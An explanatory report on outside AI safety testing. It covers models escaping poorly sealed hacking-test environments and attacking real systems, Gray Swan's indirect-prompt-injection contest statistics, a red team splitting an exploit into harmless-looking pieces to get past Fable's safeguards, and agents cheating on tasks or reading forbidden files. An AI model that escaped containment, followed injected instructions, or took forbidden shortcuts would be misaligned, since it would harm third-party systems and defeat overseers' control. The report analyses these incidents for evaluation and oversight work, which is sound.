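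By these figures, about 8% of the runs went wrong, but that is not a general rate for AI models. The task was unusually hard, and the runs were not independent, because some agents found and used accounts and material that earlier ones had left online. Irregular reported a far lower rate, under 1 in 10,000, but did not define "advanced simulation" or publish the number of simulations or incidents behind the rate. Anthropic's first review gives a rate of about 1 in 23,500 (six runs in 141,006). That is consistent with Irregular's figure but doesn't confirm it, because not all of the 141,006 runs were Irregular's tests.

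To reproduce AISI's test, a second team would need the simulated networks as well as AISI's figures, but the figures alone let outsiders judge what went wrong and how often. AISI could be more open partly because it had built the environment itself and had no customers to lose. But it too depends on laboratories for access to their models, and it still named models from two of them within a week.

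AISI also paused its riskiest hacking tests. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), by 1 October AISI had tightened its controls on internet access, added live monitoring and reviewed how it designs tests, and was ready to resume most of the paused tests.

### New conditions for outside testers

In its first statement, Meta attributed the misconfiguration to Irregular, but others held the laboratories responsible too. The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) sent Meta a letter questioning the company's own containment, its monitoring and how it decides to weaken a model's safeguards for a test. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI* that Katie Moussouris, founder of the security firm Luta Security, was "taken aback" by how long the laboratories took to notice and by their lack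 of real-time monitoring.

Anthropic largely accepted this criticism. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August 2026, it admitted that its security work earlier in the year had overlooked tests, especially those run by outside vendors. It had watched some high-risk tests live, but had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. It had also paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models, and it restarted them under new conditions that apply to every organisation testing such a model with weakened protections against hacking.

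By default, the test environment must have no internet access, and its only outside connection may be to the model itself. Before every evaluation, the tester must verify this. The tester should also have the model look for ways out of the environment beforehand, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sealed environment. Finally, the tester should confirm in advance that the task has a solution, because a model that can't reach its target is more likely to look elsewhere.

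Every prompt has to specify which targets, actions and networks are allowed. Anthropic also asks testers to phrase limits as orders, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than descriptions, such as "You do not have internet access". If the connection is open by accident, the order still applies, but the description is false and may lead a model to treat real systems as part of the exercise. During the run, a monitor has to follow the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and must end the exercise and alert a person if the model breaks these limits.

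These conditions would probably have prevented the incidents at Anthropic, since sealing the environment would have been enough, but they may be hard to meet in the time available. Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to run at least thousands of simulations, and the runs that went wrong at Anthropic took between about 10 and 34 hours each. In a 48-hour job, a 34-hour run leaves at most 14 hours to review its transcript, along with thousands of others. Anthropic has added checks to the vendor's work, but its list sets no minimum time for them.

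Some of Irregular's tests may also have to change. The New York Times' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?* reports that the company sometimes gives models an impossible task and scores the techniques they try. That practice is hard to reconcile with a rule that every task must have a solution. Scores from before and after the new conditions are also not strictly comparable, because the instructions and network settings affect what a model does.

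The conditions make tests safer but no easier for outsiders to verify. They don't require a vendor to publish its settings or announce a failed check, so only Anthropic would know whether its testers comply.

Irregular has promised a white paper on how to run hacking tests securely, including standards for internet access. OpenAI mentioned the plan on 4 August, and Irregular repeated it in a post. On 3 November, EconoTimes reported that the paper still had no publication date. Irregular's *Best Practices for Evaluations and Evaluation Suites* has a similar title but is a post from before the incidents. In it, the company observed that few people had written about how to assess the tests themselves.

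### Why agreement between laboratories can mislead

Suppose that four laboratories each report that their new model failed to take over a simulated company network. If all four used the same vendor's environment, and the target machine in it was offline, no model could have succeeded, however capable it was. This shared fault would explain why the results agree, so they would not be four separate pieces of evidence.

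Suppose, hypothetically, that one test environment in 20 has a fault of this kind. If four laboratories use four environments built separately by different teams, the chance that all four have the fault is 1 in 160,000. If they share one environment, the chance is 1 in 20, and it stays at 1 in 20 if ten more laboratories use it. At best, agreement between laboratories sharing an environment shows that the vendor's set-up gives consistent results. To replicate the finding, somebody would have to build a different environment.

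Public tests can have shared faults too, but any user can find the fault and warn the others. A customer of a private environment sees its own runs but may not know who else uses the same scenario. Anthropic found this fault only after at least six months, and then depended on Irregular to tell the other customers. Having one vendor helped at that stage, because Irregular could reach the others within days.

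The incidents were also less independent as evidence than they first appeared. For weeks the press reported a series of breakouts by different companies' models, but the breakouts shared one badly configured environment. Constantin argues that this makes them a story about managing a supplier, whereas four laboratories separately losing control of their models would have been a story about what AI can do. This is mostly right, but the models still attacked real systems when they had an open connection, and Anthropic found that its models differed in how they did so. The Hugging Face and AISI incidents are better evidence that models will go out of bounds, because they happened in other environments and for other reasons.

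Nobody has published an estimate of how the open connection affected the scores. It could have raised them if models looked up information or downloaded tools they were not supposed to have, or lowered them if models spent hours attacking the wrong company. In at least two of Anthropic's incidents, Claude left the test environment after it had trouble reaching the simulated target. The target may therefore also have been faulty, which would make those runs poor tests of Claude's skill.

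A score that is too low matters most when a vendor treats a model's failure as a sign of safety. In 2025 Irregular tested OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and concluded that they posed no significant risk as hacking tools, partly because they could not solve its hard challenges. There is no evidence that this fault affected those tests, but readers could not check whether the challenges worked as intended.

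Irregular's rate of under 1 in 10,000 counts only runs in which a model affected something outside the test environment. A run in which a model used the open connection just to look up a manual would not be counted, though its score might still be wrong. Neither Irregular nor its customers have published the total number of runs with the connection open.

No laboratory appears to have corrected a published score. Anthropic, OpenAI and Irregular described repairs, warnings and new rules, but did not identify any published results that came from the faulty environments. EconoTimes reports that Meta's security staff reviewed more than 10,000 records of their model's activity, but mentions no revised results. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report*, from July, covers the model involved in Meta's incident and assesses cybersecurity among other risks. Only Irregular and its customers have the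 files needed to check whether the fault changed any published result, which would require identifying every run with an open connection, including the harmless ones, and scoring them again.

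## Gray Swan's competitions and Cisco's DeepSeek test: what an attack success rate shows

Irregular's open connection may have spoiled scores without anyone noticing, but an attack success rate can mislead even when the test runs as planned. Gray Swan is a useful example because it has published one of its tests in unusual detail and sells others that only the customer sees.

### Public contests and private engagements

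Gray Swan opened its contest site, the Arena, in September 2024 with a competition to make chatbots break their own rules. Its chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that contestants could often get open models from Chinese laboratories to do so within minutes. He said models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours, though a clever contestant could usually beat them within about a day. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a later contest that tested agents, which are AI models that use tools to act for a user.

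More recent contests focus on indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in something an agent will read, such as an email or a web page, hoping the agent will obey them. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the laboratory Reflection AI, states that Gray Swan held six such contests between late 2025 and August 2026. Reflection's model, Beam, was one of the targets in the $300,000 contest that Reflection helped sponsor in October.

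In its private service, Gray Swan starts from the customer's system, agrees with the customer on the risks to examine and the rules of engagement, then picks attackers from the Arena's best performers. Gray Swan's *The Red Team Your AI Hasn't Faced Yet* lists what the customer gets at the end: a summary, attack transcripts, severity ratings, a repair plan and the raw data. The customer's engineers could therefore check much of the work, but everyone else sees only what the customer chooses to publish.

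Gray Swan's *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* offers laboratories "proprietary benchmarks" and findings "rigorous enough to cite in your model card". A laboratory can therefore buy a result and quote it publicly without readers being able to check it.

### One competition in detail

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the first contest in the series. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 by attacking 13 models from nine developers. Each scenario began with an agent partway through an ordinary task, such as checking its user's email, and gave the attacker control of one piece of text that the agent was about to read. The attacker had to make the agent take a specific harmful action, such as marking a message about a contract deadline as read, and usually had to keep it from telling the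 user.

Of the 41 scenarios, 18 were for agents with tools for tasks such as shopping and health care, 15 were for coding agents, and eight were for agents that operate a computer screen. The published rates for each model exclude four scenarios that served only as a pilot.

Contestants could try an attack, read the reply, and submit the attack for grading only if it looked promising. After removing duplicates, the organisers counted 271,588 attempts, 67,634 submissions and 8,648 successes. The successes were 3.2% of attempts, or 12.8% of submissions. The paper calculates the success rate per attempt, so a working attack that nobody submitted counts as a failure. There were probably few of these, because contestants were competing for prize money.

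The grader had two parts. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, by comparing what it did with an expected command, file change or click. An AI model then scored the agent's final reply from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, always including whether the agent had kept the attack hidden. Thirty-two scenarios used both parts, seven used only the program, and two used only the AI model.

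The program is fairly easy to trust because it checks a recorded fact, but the AI model had to make a judgement. The organisers based the model's passing score of 7 on experience in earlier contests and did not tune it on this contest's data. The paper includes the instructions given to the model, but does not appear to name the model or report how often it was wrong. The passing score is also slightly unclear, because the text requires a reply to score above 7, while a 7 counts as a success in the sample scoring guides.

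Some attacks succeeded against all 13 models. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate, 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest, 8.5% of about 19,600. After the contest, the organisers chose 2,679 attacks that had worked on at least one model and ran them on every model that could handle them. Several different success rates for the same two models can therefore be drawn from the paper.

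| What counts | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts in which the attack met all the criteria | 8.5% | 0.5% |
| Attempts in which the agent did the harmful thing, hidden or not | about 16% | about 2% |
| Scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded | 100% | 35% |
| Attacks that had already worked on some model | 45% | 2.5% |

(The 2% follows from the paper's other figures: only about a quarter of the harmful actions by Opus also passed the AI model's check.)

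Opus did better than Gemini on every measure, so the claim that it resisted these attacks better seems well supported. The size of the gap varies, with Gemini's rate 17 times as high as Opus's in the first row and about three times as high in the third. The ranking of some other models also changed. Gemini was clearly the weakest in the contest, but Alibaba's Qwen3 VL, at 53%, and Amazon's Nova 1 Premier, at 51%, did worse than Gemini in the reruns.

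Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable the models are within a single turn, because contestants saw the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. A real attacker would usually know less. But "upper bound" is too strong, because an attacker who starts with a collection of proven attacks can do far better than the average contestant, as the last row of the table shows.

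### How solid the contest's figures are

About 50 people accounted for roughly 88% of the activity, so the contest mostly tested the models against the habits of a small group. For agents with tools, the paper reports a success rate of 4.82%, with a 95% interval from 4.68% to 4.96%. An interval that narrow makes sense only if the attempts were nearly independent, but one person's attempts usually resemble each other.

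*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the standard correction for related attempts, which multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average size of a group of related attempts and ρ measures how alike they are. The contest averaged 585 attempts per person. If ρ were only 0.01, the variance would be 6.8 times as large as for independent attempts, and the margin of error about 2.6 times as wide. The difference between Opus and Gemini would still be clear, but a difference between two models with similar rates might not be.

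The organisers had run each attack only once per model, and when they reran the successful ones, many failed on the same model. For the Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. A single rerun isn't enough to distinguish an attack that works half the time from one that succeeded by luck, so a list of successful attacks contains both.

The organisers switched off "thinking", the step in which a model reasons before it answers, on most models but left it on for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2. They also asked developers to turn off separate safety filters, so the rates don't describe the systems customers would use. Fredrikson told Kahn in October 2026 that every model on the public Arena is "guardrailed", which seems to conflict with turning those filters off. He may have meant protections trained into the model itself, or the practice may have changed since the first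 contest.

Several laboratories helped shape the test of their own models. Anthropic proposed the competition and advised on its design and on the paper, Meta helped develop the scenarios, and OpenAI commented on the paper. Anthropic's model came first, but there is no sign that the organisers favoured it. Contestants saw only made-up names for the models, and Meta's model had a higher attack success rate than the Claude and GPT models despite Meta's help with the scenarios. However, partner laboratories receive the attacks on their own models and can train against them, so their models may do better in later rounds partly because of training against attacks by Gray Swan's contestants.

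### What Gray Swan released

Anyone can download the scenarios and the grading software and try new attacks on any model. Gray Swan withheld nearly all the contestants' attacks but published 95 that had worked on Qwen and on no closed model. These 95 are therefore among the least dangerous and least informative in the collection. Gray Swan offers to run its full set of 2,679 attacks on other models if asked.

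Gray Swan gave the complete data to two government evaluators, AISI in Britain and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI says in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that it helped with the methods of analysis and will use the data to improve its own tests.

This is far more than most vendors release. A second team could attempt a replication by building the same test environment, recruiting its own attackers and checking whether the models rank in the same order. To reproduce the 2.5% figure for Opus, it would need the full set of original attacks, which only Gray Swan and the two governments hold.

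### How many tries

Gemini's 8.5% and 100% in the contest came from the same attempts. If attempts are independent and each has the same chance of success, p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 1%, that chance is 9.6% in ten attempts and 63.4% in a hundred. A vendor that reports "goals achieved" can therefore raise its figure substantially by making more attempts, without finding a better attack.

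Real attempts are rarely so regular. Two models can both have a 1% average success rate with one attempt per goal, yet differ widely with a hundred. If each attempt on the first model has an independent 1% chance of success, whatever the goal, at least one of a hundred attempts will succeed on about 63.4% of goals. The second model's rate stays at 1% if attacks always succeed on one goal in a hundred and never on the rest. A single-attempt rate therefore can't be converted to a hundred-attempt rate, or the reverse, unless the tester also reports how the successes were spread across the goals.

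Chouldechova and colleagues found published comparisons that ignored this. In one, researchers gave their new attack method 392 tries at each goal and an established method one try. They reported that the new method succeeded on 89% of goals and the established one on 31%, and concluded that theirs was more effective. With 392 independent tries, even a 1% chance per try gives a 98% chance of at least one success.

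They also ran their own experiment on Llama 2, an old Meta model. They sent it 160 supposedly harmful requests 50 times each, with no tricks, at a setting that made its answers more random. At least one reply counted as a success for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 attack methods in an earlier study had scored 88% on the same model, also with about 50 tries. The two studies used different graders, so the five-point gap means little, but most of the earlier method's success may have come from repeated tries.

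### When the grader is wrong

Suppose a model's true attack success rate is 2%. The grader recognises 90% of real successes, but also marks 3% of failures as successes. The reported rate is then

0.90 × 2% + 0.03 × 98% = 1.8% + 2.9% = 4.7%.

More than half of the reported successes are false positives. A model that resisted every attack would still have a reported rate of 3%, and one with a true rate of 1% would have a reported rate of 3.9%. If a laboratory halved its model's true rate, the reported rate would fall by less than a fifth.

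False alarms matter most when successes are rare, because there are more failures to misjudge. The invented vendor in the first section had 500 answers to mark and reported nine successes. A grader that wrongly flagged 3% of failures would have produced about 15 false successes, so an analyst has to check the answers it flags. In Gray Swan's contest, the reported rate for Opus was only 0.5%, so the grader cannot have wrongly counted more than 0.5% of the attempts on it as successes. The rate doesn't show how many real successes the grader missed.

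A vendor that knows its grader's error rates can correct the score. In the example, it would subtract 3 from 4.7 and divide by 0.87, the difference between 90% and 3%, to recover the true rate of 2%. It could learn the error rates by having people mark a sample of answers from each model, since a grader's errors can differ between models. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models both have a true rate of 50% and the grader is right about 80% of the answers from each. The grader makes different kinds of mistakes on the two models, so one scores 46% and the other 60%.

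Earlier researchers reported that their graders often mistook an old Claude model's distinctive style of safe answer for a harmful one, but rarely made such mistakes with other models. A vendor that honestly applies the same grader to every model can therefore still rank two models wrongly.

### Fifty out of fifty

In early 2025 Cisco tested R1, a model the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek had just released. Cisco used 50 prompts from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, and reported that all 50 attacks succeeded. The company sells protection for AI systems, so it had a commercial interest in an alarming result.

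The sample was small, but 50 successes in 50 attempts are strong evidence of a high success rate across the whole collection. If attacks on R1 succeed for a share p of the prompts in the collection, the chance of that result is p⁵⁰. This chance is 5% when p is about 94%, so the one-sided 95% lower bound on the success rate is about 94%, assuming that Cisco picked the prompts at random.

The bound applies only to that collection, with Cisco's attack method and grader. It doesn't estimate how often R1 would help a real criminal. Kaur compared HarmBench and a similar public set with about 9,000 requests that people had typed into chatbots, and found that the test prompts were roughly three times as similar to each other as to the real requests. Most of those real requests came from ordinary use, and Kaur points out that no large public collection of real attackers' requests exists.

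Prompt collections can also contain requests that aren't harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests about political activities from the set that supplied the 160 requests for Llama 2, and judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of them. A 100% attack success rate on such a set would partly measure a model's willingness to answer reasonable questions. HarmBench was public, so other developers could have trained their models to refuse its prompts, which might partly explain a gap between R1 and a rival.

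Cisco's motive matters less than it would if the test were secret, because the prompts were public and anyone could download the model. A skeptic could rerun much of the work with a different grader. If a vendor reported the same result from private prompts, readers would have to trust both its motive and its method.

Later tests also found DeepSeek's models weak against attacks, though none repeated Cisco's test. CAISI reports that in its evaluation they were more vulnerable to hijacking than leading American models, and easier to trick into sending phishing emails, running malicious software and giving away users' login details. CAISI is an American government body comparing American products with Chinese ones, but contestants in Gray Swan's competition also beat DeepSeek V3.1 in every scenario they could try on it.

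These results support the general finding but don't confirm Cisco's 100% figure, because they cover different models and attacks that hijack an agent rather than ask it directly for something harmful. DeepSeek V3.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both failed in every scenario, but a smaller share of attempts succeeded against DeepSeek. Its attack success rate could accurately be reported as 100% of scenarios or as less than 8.5% of attempts.

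### The Frontier Hazard Tracker

On 1 December 2026 Gray Swan began publishing test results for models whether or not their developers had asked. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 78 models and 17 benchmarks, including resistance to attacks meant to get help with chemical or biological weapons. The results, charts and underlying data are public. The site also has pages on its methods and its independence from the laboratories, and a way to report errors. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that they don't end up in training data.

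An outsider can thus recalculate an average but can't repeat a test. The benchmark that received the most attention measures cheating, or how often an agent takes a forbidden shortcut to finish an ordinary task. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The test has 25 scenarios, and Gray Swan runs each variant of a scenario five times.

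There were probably more than 125 runs, spread unevenly across the scenarios. One variant per scenario would give 125 runs, but GPT-6.2 Sol's score of 1.1% is impossible with that number, because one bad run makes 0.8% and two make 1.6%. The gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to be due to chance. The gap between 0.8% and 1.1% might come from only a handful of runs, so it is weak evidence of a real difference.

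Faisal also reports that the seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, both Gray Swan customers. Google DeepMind, whose model did worst, is also a customer, which counts against the idea that vendors simply favour their clients. The tracker's change log for 2 December lists a result for a version of Nvidia's Nemotron labelled "Gray Swan Cygnet", so Gray Swan appears to be evaluating some of its own work, which raises a separate question about its independence.

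The tracker also reports on the Arena, where even Gray Swan's own figures count attempts differently. In a contest in November 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, and 2.8% succeeded. The earlier paper reported a similar rate, 3.2%, but it counted a whole exchange in which a contestant tried one attack as a single attempt, while the tracker counts every message from a contestant. An attacker who needs ten messages to succeed has a 10% success rate by the tracker's method and 100% by the paper's.

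Other testers' figures on cheating are even harder to compare, though all the figures could be right. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, a post from the testing firm Dreadnode, reports that cheating accounted for 37.1% of the passes on a set of hacking tasks. That is about 15% of all runs, because most runs failed. Stricter instructions cut another of the post's measures from 33.0% to 8.5%. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of its capability evaluations, but that counts every evaluation with at least some cheating, so it isn't directly comparable to the 0.8% figure.

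### Comparing two vendors

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that success rates are comparable only if they estimate the same quantity and do so accurately. Two vendors' tests must therefore match in the details a second team would need to repeat them, from the model version to the number of tries, and a reader must know each grader's errors. Vendors rarely publish enough for a reader to check even whether the tests match.

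The attackers have to be comparable as well. Adaptive attackers read each of the model's replies and change their approach, which a fixed list of attacks can't do. Dziemian and colleagues cite 2025 work by Nasr and others in which adaptive attacks easily got past defences with reported attack success rates of zero. One vendor may therefore report 0% using a fixed list and another 5% using skilled people, even if both tested the same version of a model.

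Adaptive attacks also change what counts as one trial. Kaur argues that an expert who sends a hundred messages, each shaped by the last reply, has run one trial, not a hundred. A second trial requires somebody else to start from the beginning. A vendor that reports "no successes in 500 attempts" by five people therefore has closer to five results than 500.

Kaur also suggests testing the testers on a model known to be weak. Suppose they break weak models 90% of the time and sound ones 10% of the time. If they then fail to break a new model, the odds that it is sound rise ninefold. If they instead break sound models 85% of the time, a failure is only weak evidence that the new model is sound, and even five failures in a row are weaker evidence than one failure in the first case. A high attack success rate alone doesn't show whether a vendor's test can distinguish weak models from sound ones.

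Gray Swan's contest includes a similar check. The participants who had almost no success against Opus did well against other models, so a lack of skill can't explain Opus's low attack success rate. A private test of one model has no such comparison unless the vendor adds it. Two vendors could make their figures easier to compare, without revealing their attacks, by both testing the same older model and publishing that result next to the new one.

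### When one working attack is enough

Vendors can fairly answer much of this by saying that most private tests aim to find faults. One working attack is enough for that, and it doesn't matter whether the attack works 2% or 5% of the time, whether the goals were typical, or whether another firm would have found it. Chouldechova and colleagues accept this, describing such testing as a kind of "existence proof", and direct their criticism at the percentages.

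The reply applies to the list of faults in a private report, and a vendor that sold only such lists could ignore most of the statistics. But Gray Swan also offers laboratories scores that compare a model with earlier versions and with competitors' models, and those scores are measurements. Even for a single example, a person should confirm that the grader was right and rerun the attack, since many winning attacks in the contest failed the second time.

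The reply also doesn't help when testers find nothing. By Kaur's figures, if 520 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be 0.57%, or about one in 174. A tester would need 2,995 attempts to be 95% sure of catching a failure that happens once in a thousand attempts.

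## How laboratories report vendors' findings

Gray Swan's private customers decide how much of its findings to publish. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is a good example of what reaches the public, because it names several outside testers and gives figures for their work. Fable and Mythos are the same model, but Fable is open to everyone and has extra safeguards against misuse in biology and hacking, while Mythos has fewer safeguards and is available only to approved users.

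### Outside tests in one system card

The card has more than 200 pages. Anthropic ran most of the tests itself, but outsiders ran these:

| Tester | What it tested | Reported effort | Some of what is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Labs | Whether Fable's safeguards stop it from helping to exploit known software flaws | About 74 hours, over 6,500 requests | The number of people and tasks; the wording of the attacks |
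| 10a Labs | Fable's safeguards against hacking | Over 6,700 prompts, some automated | The prompts; how the firm judged the answers |
| Gray Swan, using its program Shade | The same safeguards, with 24 pieces of flawed code and 200 chat questions | Not stated | The number of tries; how the firm judged the answers |
| Gray Swan | Resistance to hidden instructions in 37 scenarios | 1,804 attacks from its contests; results for 1, 10 and 15 tries | The attacks |
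| Gray Swan, using Shade | Resistance of coding agents to hidden instructions in 40 scenarios | 200 tries per scenario | The attacks and the scenarios |
| METR | Ability to do AI research | 10 business days of access | One source of information, which METR could not disclose |

Of the seven things a second team needs to reproduce a test, Anthropic discloses the most about the model version and the safeguards, and the least about the graders. METR published its own text. The card links to the websites of the three firms that tested Fable's hacking safeguards, but not to any reports by them.

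The list of testers also changes from one release to the next. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported hacking tests by AISI. AISI had also tested Mythos 5, but Ticong reports in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that AISI got no access to Mythos 5.1 before release. The card for Mythos 5.2, released in November, again has a section on AISI's tests. Readers who compare successive cards therefore can't assume that the same people looked for the same faults each time.

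### Eleven breaks, four or none

Trajectory Labs worked on tasks that each required code to exploit a publicly documented weakness. The firm reported 11 "candidate breaks" in four of the tasks. Anthropic read the transcripts and concluded that its policy allowed what Fable had done in all 11.

In one session, Fable found a flaw and patched it. In the other ten, the red-teamers split the job into pieces that looked defensive or educational, such as a fix and a test for it, without showing Fable the target or the overall aim. When they did state the aim, the safeguards blocked them. Six of these ten sessions produced no working exploit.

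In the remaining four, the red-teamers got an exploit with the help of a second, weaker model. In three of them, the weaker model assembled the exploit from harmless-looking material that Fable had written. The fourth exploit was for Log4Shell, a well-known flaw from 2021. Fable wrote some of the exploit's components and ran the script that combined them, while the weaker model wrote the part that aimed the attack at its target.

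The result could therefore be reported as 11 breaks, four, or none. Anthropic reported none, stating that the firm got no complete working exploit "using Fable 5.1 alone". That is accurate, and Anthropic gives enough detail for a reader to disagree with the count. But a real attacker has no reason to use Fable alone, so the important question is how much Fable contributed. A simple control, giving the weaker model the same tasks without Fable's material, would help to show this. Anthropic writes that it expects less capable models to do about as well unaided, but it doesn't report having tested this.

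The reported effort is also hard to interpret. If one person worked all 74 hours, a request went out every 41 seconds on average, so software probably sent many of them. If several people worked in parallel, there could have been more or fewer independent attempts than the hours suggest.

The card gives Anthropic's account of the 11 sessions but not Trajectory Labs's, so readers can't tell whether the firm accepted the reclassification. Anthropic doesn't mention changing the safeguards as a result. It also doesn't connect the finding to its decision to release the model, beyond a general conclusion that it has found no "critical severity" jailbreak (a jailbreak is a technique for getting around a model's safeguards). To be rated critical, a jailbreak must be easy to find, easy to turn into an attack and effective on many different tasks, and the model must add a lot to what the attacker could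 already do. A serious jailbreak could fail any one of these criteria and so not be rated critical.

### METR's findings and Anthropic's summary of them

Readers can trace METR's work on the same model in more detail, because both METR and Anthropic published what METR wrote. METR was unpaid, and Anthropic could edit the text before METR approved it (METR, 2026). Most of the evidence came from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR also ran three tests of its own.

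METR found that Mythos 5.1 did very well in a contest to speed up the training of a small language model, which was "consistent with an above-trend increase in specific capabilities" useful for AI research. The model fell short of experts on the two tests that needed the most judgement. METR concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. It added in a footnote that its work "was not meant to verify claims about compliance with any specific threshold" in Anthropic's policies.

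In the card's summary, Anthropic rates the risk from automated AI research as low and describes the model's ability to speed up research inside the company as "in line with current trends". It reports that METR's findings were "consistent with this assessment". This is fair on the main point, since METR also doubted that the model could take over research. But the summary omits the above-trend result. It also omits METR's warning about thresholds, although the passage is about whether the risk is low enough. Both appear about 40 pages later in the full text.

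Anthropic states that outside testers' input contributes to its risk assessments and launch decisions. However, it bases its conclusion that Mythos 5.1 stays below its threshold for automated research on two internal findings. Its staff had used the model extensively and did not think it could replace them, and its own measures of progress showed no dramatic acceleration. An alarming report from METR might well have changed the decision, but the card doesn't show how much weight METR's actual report had.

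The November card for Mythos 5.2 carried another statement by METR, but this one was already out of date. METR (2026) called the model "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks", based on its observations from 23 September, nearly seven weeks before the card came out. Between those dates, METR used much more internal information to complete a separate assessment of AI research at Anthropic, and it directs readers to that assessment for its broader view.

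Accidents during outside tests had a clearer effect on Anthropic's published judgements than these findings did. In the 5.1 card, Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as "low" instead of "very low" because of that summer's disclosures about hacking tests, though it adds that its arguments probably still supported "very low". The card's summary also describes a new incident in which Mythos 5.1 used a weakness in an outside partner's test environment to read files it was not supposed to reach. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity and did not name the partner in the summary.

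### A score that mostly belongs to another model

Gray Swan's test of coding agents shows that a detail about safeguards can matter a great deal. Anthropic reports that attacks succeeded in 9.26% of attempts against Fable 5.1 and 2.68% against Claude Opus 5. Those figures make Fable 5.1, the newer and more capable model, look more than three times as easy to hijack.

But when Fable's safeguards flag a request as possible hacking, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Opus 4.8 gave 95% of the valid responses in this test. Fable itself answered 369 requests, and no attack on those succeeded. The 9.26% therefore almost entirely reflects Opus 4.8. It is still a reasonable measure of what a customer would encounter, because customers get the same substitution, but it is a poor measure of Fable. The 369 clean results don't establish that Fable is safer, either, because the safeguards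 determined which requests it answered and presumably let through the ones that looked least like hacking.

With an extra filter that looks for hidden instructions, the rate fell to 2.05% of attempts, though at least one attack still worked in 18 of the 40 scenarios. A card that reported only 9.26% or only 2.05% would be accurate, but readers would draw quite different conclusions from each.

In the other test, using attacks from Gray Swan's contests, Fable 5.1 did much better. An attacker had a 0.1% chance of success with one try and a 1.0% chance with 15. Against Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another developer, the chance with 15 tries was 9.2%. Fable's result comes from five successful attacks in 7,124 runs, so a few more or fewer would change the rate noticeably, but not enough to bring it level with Gemini's.

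Another weakness of the comparison is that Anthropic, which published it, didn't know what protections its competitors' models had. Anthropic says Gray Swan tested Claude with its standard filters on, but without those meant specifically for hidden instructions. For rival models, Anthropic's understanding is that Gray Swan used the public versions, "which may or may not include additional safeguards".

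Anthropic is more open about which results it left out. It no longer reports scores for models that were targets in the contests, because contestants tailor their attacks to those models, which makes them look worse than models that weren't targeted. The rule is sensible, and stating it at least partly supplies the last of the seven items. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the rule before it saw the scores.

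Anthropic reports a 0.6% success rate for the older Fable 5 with one try, but 1.13% for runs in which the substitute model answered and 1.43% for runs in which Fable 5 answered directly. A simple average of all the runs would have to lie between 1.13% and 1.43%. Anthropic may have given each scenario equal weight in the 0.6% figure, regardless of how many runs it had, but the card doesn't explain the difference, which an outsider with the data could resolve in minutes.

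Gray Swan itself found another mistake. In earlier cards, some runs of Claude 5 models labelled "without thinking" had let the model reason before it answered. Anthropic had changed the default setting in its API, so thinking was on unless the tester switched it off. The 5.1 card discloses the error and gives results with the correct settings. There appears to have been no such correction for the faults in Irregular's environments. Readers of the earlier cards could not have found Gray Swan's error, because finding it required seeing exactly what Gray Swan's software had sent to the model.

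### Repairs without the findings

OpenAI has used outside red-teamers for its major releases since DALL-E 2 in 2022. In its September 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI states that the model resists jailbreaks much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. It bases this claim on offline tests and on "rigorous internal and external jailbreak testing and remediation".

In a separate post about preparing Astra for release, OpenAI reports that the model refused 91.5% of requests on OpenAI's own set of jailbreaks for hacking, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also reran jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing to check that old faults had not come back, a practice known as regression testing.

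These statements leave the opposite gap from the one in Anthropic's card. They report that OpenAI made repairs and that the repairs worked on a set OpenAI chose, but readers can't trace the improvement to a particular tester's findings. The phrase "internal and external" doesn't separate the two groups, so outsiders might have found most of the jailbreaks or hardly any. The 91.5% is also hard to interpret without knowing how OpenAI built the set. If many of the jailbreaks in it resemble ones that Astra learned to refuse in training, the figure measures the repair and is much weaker evidence about a jailbreak that nobody has tried yet.

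A shorter safety overview for the same model is even less specific. In it, OpenAI writes that Astra responds more safely to difficult requests taken from real use and from "adversarial human red-teaming", and refers readers to the full card for more. OpenAI does not say in the overview whether the red-teamers worked for the company.

### What is known of the contracts

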